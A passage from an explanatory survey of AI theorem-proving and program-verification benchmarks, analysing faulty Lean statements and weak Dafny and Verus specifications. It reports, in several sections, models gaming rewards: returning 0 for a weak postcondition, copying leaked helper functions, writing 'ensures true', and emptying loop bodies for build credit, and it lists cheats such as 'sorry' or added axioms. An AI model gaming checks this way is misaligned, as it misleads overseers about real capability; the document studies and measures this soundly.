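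The number of certified defects in miniF2F depends on which of its seven versions is used. A November 2023 version has 13, and a later version from the same repository has six. A version corrected by the company Harmonic has none, but not all its statements are faithful to the original problems. One original problem defines an operation on two numbers as *a*ᵇ + *b*ᵃ, and the task is to prove that applying it to 2 and 6 gives 100. In Harmonic's version, the task is only to prove that 2⁶ + 6² = 100, so the prover no longer has to apply the definition.

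Automatic checkers can't detect this kind of simplification, so Ammanamanchi and colleagues also asked language models to compare the Lean statements with the original problems. On 92 problems with known labels, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning caught 87% of the errors, but 70% of the errors it reported were false alarms. Newer models may do better.

Human judgement can fail here too. One of the paper's main examples is a ProofNet exercise on linear maps, whose Lean version omits the condition that the space is finite-dimensional. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrongly call this condition essential. The result holds in every vector space, given the axiom of choice, which Lean's mathematics library uses freely, so the Lean version is true and more general than the textbook exercise.

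The same example shows a problem with how they sort the faults, because they describe omissions in general as making a theorem easier. Omitting part of the conclusion does make it easier, since the prover has less to show. But omitting a hypothesis gives the prover less to work with, so the theorem is harder to prove and may be false.

### False statements lower scores and weak ones raise them

One of the paper's examples shows how a small error can make a statement false. The original problem defines *P* = *t*² − 12*t* + 180 for *t* from 1 to 6 and asks when *P* is 160. The answer is *t* = 2. The Lean version makes *t* a natural number, so at *t* = 2 the subtraction 4 − 24 gives 0 and *P* is 180. The claim that *P* is 160 exactly when *t* is 2 is therefore false, and every prover will fail on it.

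To measure the effect, Ammanamanchi and colleagues hand-corrected 20 statements, drawn from four datasets, that their checkers had certified as unprovable. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B solved none of the original statements, but solved three and two of the corrected ones, respectively. The zeros are also mildly reassuring about the proof checker, since it would have had to be broken to accept a proof of an unprovable statement. The 20 statements in effect served as the canaries that GasStationManager had proposed, although 20 are too few to rule out a rare shortcut.

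The effect on a whole benchmark depends on how many statements are false and how many of the corrected versions the prover can solve. The checkers found 55 counterexamples in FormalMath's full set, or about 1% of its problems. If a prover solved 15% of those after correction, as DeepSeek's did in the small test, its score would rise by only about 0.15 percentage points. A stronger prover's score would rise more, because it could solve more of the corrected versions.

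Weak statements have the opposite effect. One textbook exercise asks for a proof that any group of order 312 has a normal Sylow *p*-subgroup for some prime *p* that divides 312. The Lean version does not require *p* to be prime or to divide 312, so a prover can choose *p* = 1, which makes the exercise trivial. Outside the standard benchmarks, Harmonic's prover Aristotle solved a Lean version of problem 124 from a list of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that the formulation was weaker than Erdős had intended, and that nobody had noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

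They also compared ProofNet, a set of 371 undergraduate exercises, with its corrected version, ProofNet#. Repairing the weakened statements lowered the pass rates of the provers they tested. The corrected version also has one statement with a counterexample instead of five, which alone should have raised scores slightly. The weak statements therefore probably affected ProofNet scores more than the false ones did.

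The two effects can cancel. In a hypothetical benchmark of 200 problems, a prover solves 100, for a score of 50%. Twenty of the statements are false, and the prover would solve three of them after correction. Another five are too weak, and the prover solved all five but would solve only two of the corrected versions. Correcting all 25 statements adds three solutions and removes three, so the score stays at 50% even though one problem in eight was faulty. A second prover that also started at 50% might gain two solutions and lose all five of the too-weak problems, which would lower its score to 48.5% and reveal a real difference that the original tie hid.

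People usually find faulty statements by reading them closely after a prover has solved them, as happened with DeepSeek's 49 PutnamBench solutions. This catches weak statements but tends to miss false ones, which look like hard problems that nobody has solved yet.

### Current checks on proofs and statements

One remedy is to let the prover try to disprove each statement as well as prove it. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues did this with EasyProver in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026). EasyProver divides the work on a proof among copies of an Anthropic model. On NTP4VC, a benchmark of 600 proof obligations from software verification, EasyProver proved 588 and disproved nine, so at least 1.5% of the statements were false as written.

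False statements seem to be more common in Verina, a set of 189 Lean tasks about small programs. According to Harmonic's figures, quoted by Ganguly and colleagues, Aristotle proved 160 of the tasks and settled 183 by proof or disproof, so it disproved 23, or 12% of the benchmark. EasyProver's 100% on Verina also counts disproofs. If EasyProver's tasks were identical to Harmonic's, no system could validly prove more than 166 of them, or 88%.

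A very high score also limits how many of a benchmark's statements can be false. EasyProver proved 669 of the 672 problems in the current PutnamBench. A statement with a valid proof can't be false unless Lean's logic is inconsistent, so at most three of the 672 are false. Some could still be too weak, which a proof wouldn't reveal.

For these results, Ganguly and colleagues used comparator, Lean's strictest checking tool. EasyProver's agents can change only the body of a proof, because everything in the file up to and including the theorem statement is frozen. Comparator then compiles the finished file separately from the tools the agents used during the search, and an agent's own report of success doesn't count.

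Ganguly and colleagues name three ways an agent could cheat: weakening the theorem, leaving a `sorry`, or adding an axiom. Their setup blocks all three, but counts of accepted proofs don't show how often the agent tried them.

A frozen statement must still be worth proving. For a new set of harder tasks, Ganguly and colleagues had a separate agent write properties of translated Rust programs before the prover saw them, so the prover could not choose easy ones. They also filtered out trivial and vacuous properties. EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000 sampled properties (52.7%).

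Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *VeriSoftBench* from 500 theorems in existing software projects, all with complete human proofs. They required that neither the proof nor any lemma behind it contain a `sorry`, so low scores can't be blamed on false or unprovable statements. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the four models they tested on the full set, solved 41% when they gave it the relevant definitions and lemmas. They count a task as solved if the Lean compiler accepts any of eight proofs or their repaired versions. This test is weaker than comparator's unless the software around the compiler also rejects `sorry` warnings and new axioms.

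Many benchmark files use `sorry` as a placeholder for the missing proof, which can create a loophole because later code can then cite the unproved theorem as if it were proved. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend the keyword `proof_wanted` instead, which makes Lean check that the statement is well formed without letting later code cite it.

The Lean project also runs a public leaderboard of hard theorems for AI systems. It ranks systems by the number of main problems they solve, excluding internal test problems. Axiom Math's prover ranks first with 264. Readers can open each entry to check the formal statements and, where available, the proofs. Outsiders could not at first check DeepSeek's PutnamBench proofs this way because they were unreleased.

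Even at this level, the statements are worth reading. In one problem on the Lean leaderboard, the solver must define the Jacobian of a curve, a geometric object used to study the curve, and prove results about it. The conditions that tie the Jacobian to its curve all require a rational point, meaning a point whose coordinates lie in the chosen number system. For curves without such a point, the statement appears to allow a solver to define the Jacobian as a single point, which is usually wrong. The leaderboard entry doesn't show whether any system has done this, and a solution that did would still match the required statement exactly.

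## What does a Dafny generator learn when the given specification is too weak?

A weak Lean statement in a benchmark can inflate a prover's score. A weak specification in a training task can do more lasting damage, because each reward for satisfying it makes the model more likely to produce similar answers. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), an MIT master's thesis, describes a case in Dafny.

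Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to fill in the empty body of a Dafny method. The tasks came from the Vericoding benchmark, introduced in *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025). Each task began as an English problem description in APPS, a set of Python coding exercises, and a language model wrote the Dafny specification. Tan used 618 tasks for training and held back 265 for validation. The total, 883, is the number of APPS tasks Bursuc and colleagues had before their quality checks cut the set to 677, so Tan's first run probably included some tasks they had rejected as faulty.

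A program received a reward of 1 if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it failed verification but compiled with verification switched off, and 0 otherwise. Any program that failed an integrity audit also received 0. The audit compared the `requires` and `ensures` clauses with the originals and checked for ways of disabling the verifier, such as `assume false` and the attribute `{:verify false}`.

The 0.1 reward for building affects training more than its size suggests. Tan sampled eight programs per task and used a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization, which scores each program's reward relative to the rest of its group. If one program builds and the other seven earn nothing, it gets the same advantage as a verified program would in its place. The tenfold difference between the two rewards matters only when both kinds of program appear in one group. On tasks where the model can't verify anything,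 training therefore pushes it as strongly towards code that compiles as it would towards a proof.

### How many programs verified?

Before training, the mean validation reward was 0.022. A program that builds earns at least 0.1, so at most 22% of the untrained model's programs can have built, and the model had to learn to write valid Dafny, among other things. The mean validation reward rose to 0.581 at step 430 and fell to 0.539 by step 500, while the training reward climbed to 0.752. Tan attributes the gap between the two rewards to overfitting, which may be right. But some of the fall could be luck, because it is equivalent to only about 11 verified programs out of 265, and the peak is the best of roughly 100 evaluations, each with a single sample per task.

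Tan's abstract reports a rise from 2.2% to 58.1%, but these figures include 0.1 credit for each program that built without verifying, so they can overstate the share that verified. Let *v* be the share of programs that verified and *b* the share that built without verifying, so that *v* + 0.1*b* = 0.581 at the peak. If *b* is zero, *v* is 58.1%. If every program that failed to verify still built, then *b* = 1 − *v*, which gives 0.9*v* = 0.481 and *v* = 53.4%. So between 53% and 58% of programs verified at the peak, a large improvement over the untrained model, which verified at most 2.2%.

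### Returning zero and calling the answer

To find out where the gains came from, Tan read the model's programs for a few validation tasks and found two kinds of exploit.

In a task called Cowbell Packing, the only postcondition was `ensures result >= 0`. The model's entire method body was `result := 0;`. Dafny correctly accepted this because zero is not negative, but the program ignores its input and does not solve the packing problem.

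The other exploit used a helper function that the specification itself supplied. With the preconditions and a second postcondition left out, the task and the model's answer look like this:

```dafny
function RemainingFarmArea(a: int, b: int): int { a * b - a - b + 1 }

method solve(a: int, b: int) returns (result: int)
  ensures result == RemainingFarmArea(a, b)
{
  result := RemainingFarmArea(a, b);
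}
```

Tan calls both of these specification hacking, but they aren't equally bad. The cowbell program is useless to anyone who wanted the problem solved. The farm program computes what the specification requires on every valid input, and someone writing the body by hand would have typed the same formula. Calling the helper matters more when it is a slow recursive definition and the exercise is to write an efficient loop, because the model can then skip the loop invariants, which are usually the hard part. The specification reveals too much in that case, so a success shows little about the model's skill even though the program is correct.

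The leak depends on whether the helper is declared as a `function` or a `ghost function`. According to Dafny's FAQ, a plain `function` has been executable since Dafny 4, while a `ghost function` exists only for specifications and proofs. In Dafny 3 a plain `function` was ghost, so ordinary code couldn't have called this helper. Bursuc and colleagues use ghost functions to reduce leakage, but two APPS tasks printed in their appendix still have executable helpers that count the multiples of a number in a range. In one of these tasks, a single call to the helper satisfies every postcondition.

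Even when a formula is in a ghost function, the model can see it and copy it. Bursuc and colleagues accept that specifications will usually leak some of the implementation, expect models to use what leaks, and put the responsibility on whoever writes the specification. They disagree with Tan about what counts as a shortcut, so two people could report very different exploit rates for the same programs depending on which view they took.

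Unlike `assume false`, neither trick works everywhere. `result := 0;` fails when returning 0 doesn't satisfy the postconditions, so a model can't use it to get past a complete specification. The model has learned to do the least that the specification requires, which is a problem mainly for people who write weak specifications. Tan did not test whether training on weak tasks also made the model worse at well-specified ones.

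### Why there is no exploit rate

The audit was on throughout the run, so the only shortcuts that were rewarded were those it couldn't detect. Both exploits leave the contract unchanged and make no assumptions. Tan also defines a "hack rate", the share of verifier passes in which the model changed the specification or used a forbidden construct, but reports no value for it in these experiments. The hack rate would not have counted either exploit, because both satisfy the stricter test.

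The evidence for the exploits comes from the five validation tasks, out of 265, for which Tan logged outputs at every checkpoint. Five tasks are too few to estimate an exploit rate. Tan doesn't state how they were chosen, but even if they were a random sample and exactly two had been exploited, a standard 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 5% to 85%.

On the same five tasks, Tan found that the verified programs were short and that the outputs quickly came to resemble the final ones. Both results are consistent with the model exploiting the weak specification, but also with it settling early on short, correct answers. The similarity score compares each output with the final one, so it has to reach its maximum by the end of training whatever the model has learned.

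Tan concludes that much of the progress was specification hacking. The examples prove that some of it was, but "much" is a guess.

Other figures give a rough idea of how common faulty specifications are in this benchmark. An automatic check by Bursuc and colleagues flagged placeholder values in 36 of the 677 APPS tasks in Dafny (5%). They also read a sample of accepted solutions in three languages and judged roughly 9% of the specifications too weak. The share of exploits among successes could be higher than the share of tasks with weak specifications, because those tasks are easier to pass. If 10% of tasks had weak specifications and the model passed all of them and 55% of tasks overall, 18% of its passes would be spurious.

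### Filtering the tasks

To fix this, Tan removed bad tasks from the data. Claude Opus 4.5 gave each task separate scores from 0 to 3 for how faithful the specification was to the English description, how much of the solution it leaked, and how difficult the task was. This time Tan started from all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the benchmark, not just the APPS ones, and kept 1,149 of them, 919 for training and 230 for testing. Tan kept only 196 of the 677 APPS tasks (29%), compared with 953 of the 1,657 from other sources (58%).

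The share of tasks removed, half the benchmark and 71% of its APPS tasks, doesn't measure how many had defective specifications, because the filter also dropped tasks that Claude rated as too easy and Tan doesn't break down the removals by reason. A task might also fail on both counts, since a weak specification, such as one whose only postcondition is `result >= 0`, makes the task easy. Some leaky tasks remain after filtering because Tan deliberately allowed some leakage.

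### The scores after filtering

Tan then trained the 7B model again on the filtered tasks. A third run used a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, which had up to four attempts per task and received Dafny's error messages after each failure. That run also gave cheating a lower reward than honest failure. The last column of the table shows the same calculation as above for the two 7B runs.

| Run | Checkpoint | Reported score on held-out tasks | Share verified |
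|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, APPS tasks, one attempt | before training | mean reward 0.022 | 0–2% |
| | best (step 430) | mean reward 0.581 | 53–58% |
| | last (step 500) | mean reward 0.539 | 49–54% |
| 7B, filtered tasks, one attempt | before training | mean reward 0.003 | 0% |
| | best (step 120) | mean reward 0.247 | 16–25% |
| | last (step 150) | mean reward 0.097 | 0–10% |
| 30B, filtered tasks, up to four attempts | before training | 5.4% verified | 5.4% |
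| | best | 32.5% verified | 32.5% |
| | last | 31.1% verified | 31.1% |

The filtered 7B run's last score was 0.097, close to the 0.1 a model would earn if all its programs built and none verified. Over 230 tasks, that mean could come from 22 verified programs and three that only built, or from no verified programs and 223 that built. The training reward at that point was 0.090, also just below 0.1. The model may have fallen back on code that only compiles. Tan describes this drift towards buildable templates in the first run, but doesn't publish the split between verified and built programs needed to confirm it in the filtered run.

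In the abstract, Tan reports that multi-turn training raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. These numbers come from different runs and measure different things: 9.7% is the small model's final mean reward with one attempt, while 31.1% is the share of tasks the larger model verified within four attempts. The larger model started at 5.4%. Tan acknowledges that the gain is not a clean estimate of the effect of feedback, because model size, training method, reward and number of attempts all changed at once.

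The extra attempts seem to have helped little. In a logged sample of 320 validation episodes, the 30B model produced 90 verified programs, 87 of them on the first try. About half of the training episodes that began with a failure (293 of 558) ended in empty or nearly empty edits. In one, the model wrote a serious loop whose invariant Dafny couldn't prove, then replaced the whole body with empty braces. The empty body still built, so under the reward rule it earned the same 0.1 as the loop.

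The model did make some real repairs. On a task to find the largest element of an array, its fourth attempt split the property it had to prove into two invariants, which state that the value occurs in the part of the array searched so far and that no element there exceeds it. Dafny accepted the proof. Tasks with weak specifications let the model avoid this kind of work.

### More honest scores, or harder tasks?

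Tan argues that scores fell after filtering because reward became harder to get without real verification skill. But the filter deliberately removed easy tasks, which would have lowered scores even if every original specification had been perfect.

The change of source probably explains little of the drop. Bursuc and colleagues tested nine off-the-shelf models, which averaged 53% on the APPS tasks and 54% on all the Dafny tasks, so the unfiltered Dafny benchmark was about as hard as APPS for these models. This isn't conclusive, because the models may have passed some APPS tasks by the same exploits.

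The output format is another possible cause. In the filtered runs, the model had to return its code as a JSON list, and the 30B model got this format wrong in about 70% of its validation turns at the start of training. The 7B model may have spent part of its much shorter run learning this format.

Filtering also made it harder to learn from the remaining tasks, because a group is useful only if its rewards differ. If each program succeeds with probability *p*, Tan notes, a group of *K* programs contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − *p*ᴷ − (1 − *p*)ᴷ. For groups of eight, that is 99% when the model solves a task half the time but only 15% when it solves it 2% of the time. Weak tasks had supplied many easy successes. Without them, the model had fewer verified programs to learn from, so its low score may partly reflect having learned less than it would have from more suitable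 tasks. The reward for building makes this worse, because it replaces the missing successes with a signal that has nothing to do with proofs.

The filtered run's score fell from 0.247 to 0.097 in its last 30 steps. Neither honesty nor difficulty can explain this, since the tasks stayed the same. Training went wrong in some way, so the best checkpoints are a fairer comparison than the last ones. At the best checkpoints, the share verified drops from 53–58% to 16–25%, a large drop but much smaller than the one between the final scores.

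The filtered scores could even be too high. More than half of the filtered tasks come from DafnyBench and a set based on the NumPy library. Before filtering, Bursuc and colleagues flagged 42% of the DafnyBench tasks and 21% of the NumPy tasks as near-duplicates. Unless Tan kept similar tasks together in either the training set or the held-out set, some held-out tasks closely resemble tasks the model trained on.

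Tan's reading is therefore plausible but unproven. The filter very likely removed some exploitable tasks, and a pass on the filtered set is probably better evidence of skill than a pass on the original one. But the size of the drop can't be used to estimate how many of the original passes were exploits. A better test would score the original 265 validation tasks for faithfulness, leakage and difficulty, then compare the first model's pass rates on sound and faulty tasks of similar difficulty. That would need no new training, but difficulty would have to be judged from the English description, because a weak specification makes any task look easy.

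## How often do models write specifications that are too weak?

Tan's model could only exploit specifications that were already weak. A model that writes the specification itself can make any task easy, because a verifier checks whether the program meets the specification, not how much the specification requires. For example, the model can add `ensures true` to a Dafny method, which gives the verifier nothing extra to prove. Dafny would still check that the code terminates and stays within its array bounds, but `requires false` removes those checks too, because Dafny then assumes the method is never called.

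Most weak specifications are less obvious than these. For the `IndexOf` method, a model could write only `ensures 0 <= n <= xs.Length`. This postcondition is true and looks useful, but it doesn't mention the key.

### Rewarding the model for passing

In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models of five sizes to add specifications to finished Dafny code. The models first learned to imitate 3,000 annotated programs (supervised fine-tuning), then trained with reinforcement learning on another 4,500. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the reference specifications for all of these programs and for the 512 held-out programs in the main test.

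The first version of the reward gave credit for code that compiled and for code that Dafny verified. The models learned to leave out clauses they couldn't prove and to add clauses that are trivially true, such as `ensures -1.111 == -1.111`.

Yan and colleagues responded by adding a subset reward, which the model earns only if its specification is at least as strong as the reference. Dafny has to prove two implications, where *R* is the reference and *G* is the generated specification:

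- *R*-pre ⇒ *G*-pre
- *R*-pre ⇒ (*G*-post ⇒ *R*-post)

The first means that the generated specification allows every input the reference allows. The second means that, on those inputs, any output satisfying the generated postconditions also satisfies the reference ones.

Suppose the reference for `IndexOf` has the original three postconditions and no precondition, and the model writes only `ensures 0 <= n <= xs.Length`. Dafny verifies this. But if the array is [5] and the key is 7, the model's version allows the answer 0, which the reference forbids because the element at position 0 is not 7. The second implication fails, so the model gets no subset reward. If the model writes all three postconditions but adds `requires xs.Length > 0`, the first implication fails because the reference also covers empty arrays.

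The table gives the results on the 512 held-out programs with one attempt each. "Strong" means at least as strong as the reference.

| Model size | Fine-tuned only: verified | Strong | Verifier reward: verified | Strong | Subset reward added: verified | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 33.6% | 18.0% | 92.8% | 20.7% | 65.8% | 30.1% |
| 1.5B | 41.6% | 22.1% | 86.0% | 27.0% | 72.4% | 40.4% |
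| 3B | 48.0% | 26.6% | 85.2% | 30.7% | 75.0% | 44.7% |
| 7B | 53.3% | 27.9% | 89.1% | 30.7% | 78.1% | 49.8% |
| 14B | 62.9% | 34.2% | 92.6% | 37.3% | 85.9% | 55.3% |

The two rates give a spurious-pass rate, the share of verified specifications that fail the strength test. After fine-tuning, it was 45–48% at every model size. The verifier reward raised it to 60–78%, and adding the subset reward lowered it to 36–54%. At 7B, the verifier reward increased the verified share by 36 percentage points but the strong share by only 3, so nearly all of the net gain came from weak specifications.

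Much of the weakness was there before any reinforcement learning, though. GPT-4o, which Yan and colleagues prompted but didn't train, wrote specifications that verified for 12.1% of the programs and were strong for 7.0%, so about 42% of its passes were spurious by the same test. Only the rise above this level suggests that the models exploited the reward.

The strength test can also be wrong. Yan and colleagues give an example of a method that looks for a princess in a square grid. The reference specification assumes the grid contains a princess and guarantees that the method returns her position. The model trained with the subset reward wrote a specification that also covers grids without a princess, and Yan and colleagues call it strictly stronger. But one of its postconditions applies only when both coordinates are −1 and the other only when neither is, so as printed it allows (−1, 0),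 which the reference forbids. Dafny ran the comparison inside the program, so it may have relied on what the code returns. If that happened often, the strong shares in the table are too high.

### How many specifications are completely trivial?

Yan and colleagues examined 115 failures from a 3B model trained with the subset reward. Dafny couldn't prove the specification in 51 cases, the specification was weaker than the reference in 60, and it was trivial in four (three used `ensures true` and one stated that something equals itself). Some of the 60 may not be weaker than the reference, because the category includes comparisons that failed to parse.

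Four of the 115 failures, or 3.5%, were trivial. The model was probably the version with two extra training terms to keep its outputs varied, which failed the strength test on 58% of programs. If so, about 2% of all its outputs were trivial. The sample seems representative, since it implies that 26% of outputs failed verification, close to the measured 27%. But with only four cases, the true rate could easily be half or double this estimate. Yan and colleagues print examples of trivial clauses from the models trained on the verifier reward alone, but give no count.

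### Testing specifications with wrong answers

The subset reward is all or nothing, so a specification that almost matches the reference earns no more than `ensures true`, and one that improves on the reference earns no more than one that matches it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Negative Tests as Completeness Signal for Formal Specification Synthesis*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built SpecRL, which gives partial credit using negative tests. Each test pairs an input with an output that the program can never produce for it. A good specification should reject every pair.

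To make the negative tests, a language model proposes inputs, the program runs on them, and the model replaces each output with a plausible wrong one. For example, one method returns the largest number in an array, or −1 if the array is empty. For [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], the right answer is 5, and three negative tests use 14 (the sum), 100 and 3 instead. A fourth uses 99 for the empty array.

A weak specification might require a non-empty array and guarantee only that the result is at least as large as every element. It rejects 3 but accepts 14 and 100, which are both larger than every element. It also accepts 99 for the empty array, because the precondition excludes that input and the guarantee doesn't apply, so it scores one out of four. Adding that the result must occur in the array, and that an empty array gives −1, raises the score to four out of four.

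The full reward is 0.05 for output in the right format, 0.15 for compiling, 0.30 for verifying, and up to 0.50 for the share of negative tests rejected. On its own, this formula would give `ensures true` half the maximum even though it rejects no wrong answers. Huang and colleagues therefore give zero to any output that contains vacuous clauses such as `ensures true`, `ensures x == x` or `requires false`. Outputs that contain `assume` or change the original code also get zero. They report that without the rule against vacuous clauses, the model quickly collapsed into writing them. They don't give the rate of trivial specifications with or without the rule, so the four in 115 from *Re:Form* is the closest thing to a published frequency.

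They trained two versions of each of Yan and colleagues' fine-tuned models, one with negative tests and one with a subset-style reward instead. They tested the models on 232 longer programs, which averaged 227 lines, and averaged the results over eight attempts at each.

| Model size | Verified: fine-tuned only | Subset-style reward | Negative tests | Wrong answers rejected: fine-tuned only | Subset-style reward | Negative tests |
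|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.2% | 2.9% | 3.6% | 16.7% | 17.0% | 19.0% |
| 1.5B | 1.7% | 3.1% | 4.4% | 17.8% | 19.5% | 22.2% |
| 3B | 3.8% | 6.6% | 8.0% | 17.1% | 17.8% | 22.7% |
| 7B | 5.4% | 7.8% | 10.4% | 18.2% | 17.6% | 24.3% |

The negative tests raised both measures at every size. Huang and colleagues explain why demanding stronger specifications also made more programs verify. These programs contain several methods, and Dafny checks each one using only the specifications of the methods it calls, so a weak specification can make a caller's proof fail. Single-method tasks have no callers, so a weak specification can't cause this kind of failure.

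The right half of the table overstates the gain in strength, because outputs that don't compile score zero on the negative tests and reinforcement learning made many more outputs compile. Among outputs that compiled, the 7B model's rejection rate rose from 27% to 31%, and the 0.5B model's fell from 28% to 25%. This correction is also imperfect, since the programs that newly compiled may be harder to specify.

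Huang and colleagues also applied the strength test from *Re:Form*. With negative tests, 5.9% of the 7B model's specifications were at least as strong as the reference, so at least 44% of its verified specifications were not. That share was at least 46% with fine-tuning alone and at least 61% with the subset-style reward. The negative tests thus nearly doubled the number of verified specifications but left their typical strength about the same.

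Huang and colleagues also trained the 1.5B model with parts of the reward removed. Without the negative tests, the share of wrong answers rejected fell from 22.2% to 19.1%, and the share of programs that verified fell from 4.4% to 4.2%. Without the reward for verifying, the model wrote demanding specifications that it could rarely prove. The rejection rate rose to 29.4%, but only 1.6% of programs verified.

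### Specifications from models without this training

In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made the largest measurement on general-purpose models. They collected 13,716 specifications, with accompanying proofs, for 762 Verus tasks, using five language models in four workflows. They checked each specification for vacuous clauses, tested it on correct and incorrect input-output pairs, and used Verus to try to prove it equivalent to a reference specification.

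Of the specifications that Verus accepted, only 42.3% completed all three checks without being flagged. The input-output tests alone rejected 23.6%. One accepted specification, for a function that returns a shortest list from a collection, required the result to have the minimum length but did not require it to come from the collection. For the lists [1, 2] and [3], it would allow the answer [9].

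The other 57.7% were not necessarily too weak, because equivalence requires proofs in both directions. A specification also fails if it promises more than the reference or covers more inputs, and 84.1% of the accepted specifications that failed the comparison failed in this direction. Some of those failed in the other direction too, but only the remaining 16% failed purely because they seemed too weak. The comparison can also reject harmless differences, since it compares postconditions even on inputs that the preconditions exclude, and Verus may fail to prove an implication that is true.

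Papers on this subject use "soundness" and "completeness" in opposite senses, which makes their results easy to misread. Wang and colleagues call a specification "sound" if it is at least as strong as the reference. Huang and colleagues call strength "completeness" and use "soundness" to mean that the program satisfies the specification.

*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Yan et al., 2026) compares eight prompts and ten models on a small scale, then runs a larger test with the best prompt and the best three models. VeriFast is a verifier for C and Java. The study measures whether a specification preserves the function's intended behaviour separately from whether the code verifies, since either can hold without the other. It cites an earlier VeriFast study, by Rego and others, in which GPT-4o wrote specifications that preserved the behaviour but could not be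 verified. A benchmark that counts only verified programs would score those specifications below the postcondition `ensures true`, which guarantees nothing about a function's result.

### When the reference is the problem

Most of these rates depend on a reference specification, and a mismatch may come from an error in the reference. Wang and colleagues flagged 61 of their 762 references as suspicious and judged 36 of those, or 4.7% of the total, probably defective. They did not review the other 701 in the same way. When they repaired one reference by restoring a missing guarantee, 10 of the 11 generated specifications that had failed against it proved equivalent to the repaired version.

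References written by a language model can be weaker still. Huang and colleagues describe a method that searches a list for an item with a given name. Its reference guarantees that a matching item exists if the method returns "found", but guarantees nothing if it returns "not found". A method that always returned "not found" would satisfy it, much like the faulty `IndexOf`. The reference rejected only two of the eight negative tests. The model trained with the subset-style reward added a guarantee about the first item in the list, and the resulting specification earned full credit and rejected five. The model trained with negative tests wrote a specification that covered the whole list and rejected all eight.

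One of Yan and colleagues' examples of a weak specification has a similar problem. The program processes weather data, and the model's precondition requires humidity and pressure to be zero or more. The reference specification requires every value to be at least −273.15, which is absolute zero in degrees Celsius and makes no sense as a limit on humidity. The model's precondition fails the comparison because it excludes negative humidity.

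Errors in the other direction are also easy to miss. For a method that divides 100 by *x* and rounds down, the *Re:Form* model required *x* to be non-zero and to divide 100 exactly. The second condition needlessly narrows the specification, since the code also works for *x* = 3. Yan and colleagues present the example as a success because the model made a hidden assumption explicit, but their own strength test would reject this specification against a reference that required only a non-zero *x*.

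A failed comparison is weak evidence about any single specification, because the reference may be bad. The differences between training methods are more reliable, because Yan and colleagues scored all their models against the same references. Bad references can't easily explain why the verifier reward raised the spurious-pass rate from about 46% to 60% or more.

### Doing without a reference

*VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) checks the specification against the program itself instead of a reference. Its equivalence score requires the code to satisfy the specification and the specification to allow only what the code does. To check the second condition, a short Dafny test assumes that an arbitrary output satisfies the specification, calls the method on the same input, and asserts that the two outputs are equal. If the specification for the maximum of *a* and *b* requires only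 that the result be at least *a*, the assertion fails because many numbers meet that requirement.

They first scored the specifications that come with existing Dafny benchmarks, which other researchers use as references. The pass rates were 76% for DafnySynthesis, 61% for CloverBench and 43% for DafnyBench. The test is strict enough to reject some good specifications. Dafny reasons about a method call using only the method's specification, so the assertion holds only when the specification allows exactly one output, and many sensible specifications allow several. For example, a search specification that allows any position where the key occurs would fail on an array with duplicates, even though nothing is wrong with it.

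A specification can also fail the test for technical reasons. In one example, Zeng and colleagues fault the specification of a method that swaps an array's first and last elements because it doesn't state that the array's length stays the same. But a Dafny array's length can never change, so stating this would add nothing. The 24%, 39% and 57% of specifications that failed are therefore upper limits on how many were too weak by this standard.

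Zeng and colleagues tested models on newly generated algorithm problems, asking each model to write both the code and the specification. GPT-5 had the highest equivalence rate, 2.65% with four attempts per problem. Many of these successes were spurious because the model had simplified the program until it was easy to describe exactly. A method that always returns 0, with the postcondition that the result is 0, would get a perfect equivalence score on any problem. To catch this, Zeng and colleagues added a second step that translates the specification back into English and has Claude Sonnet 4 compare it with the original request. Claude Sonnet 4 solved none of the problems under both steps, though Zeng, Che and colleagues (2025) had reported 4.83% for it in the preprint. These are 2025 models, and newer ones would probably do much better.

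Negative tests have a related weakness, because they too treat whatever the program does as correct. In one of Yan and colleagues' small case studies, a method that should return the absolute value of *x* has a bug and always returns *x*. The strongest true specification, that the output equals *x*, would verify and reject every other output, so it would earn SpecRL's full reward while recording the bug as intended behaviour. The *Re:Form* model wrote that the result must be zero or more, and Dafny rejected the program. This outcome is more useful to a programmer, but a verifier reward counts it as a failure.

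### Comparing specifications with the original task

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, asked agents to translate 581 problem statements from Codeforces, a programming competition site, into Verus specifications. To check each specification without relying on a reference or the model's own code, they compiled it into ordinary code and ran it on the site's official tests and on "hacks", inputs that competitors had designed to break each other's solutions. To pass, a specification had to accept every valid input and correct output and reject every invalid input and incorrect output.

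Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the six models, succeeded on 77.8% of the problems. The other frontier models succeeded on 51–58% and the open ones on 21–26%. The failure rates range from 22% to almost 80%, but they too combine specifications that are too weak with others that are too strong. Agarwal and colleagues describe three recurring faults: accepting wrong outputs, rejecting correct ones, and omitting assumptions about the input. Only the first makes a program easier to verify. Omitting an input assumption makes verification harder, because the program must then work on inputs that the problem never allowed. For example, a program that assumes a sorted array may become impossible to verify if the specification doesn't require the array to be sorted.

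These figures depend heavily on the tests used. Success rates fell steadily as Agarwal and colleagues added more, and more varied, tests, and the hacks exposed faults that the official tests had missed. A language model acting as judge missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught, so studies that rely on such a judge probably undercount bad specifications.

The agents in this benchmark wrote only the specification, with no program to verify against it, so weakening it would not have helped them. Their failures therefore show how hard it is to state a task precisely.

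## How often do prompted models and coding agents skip the proof?

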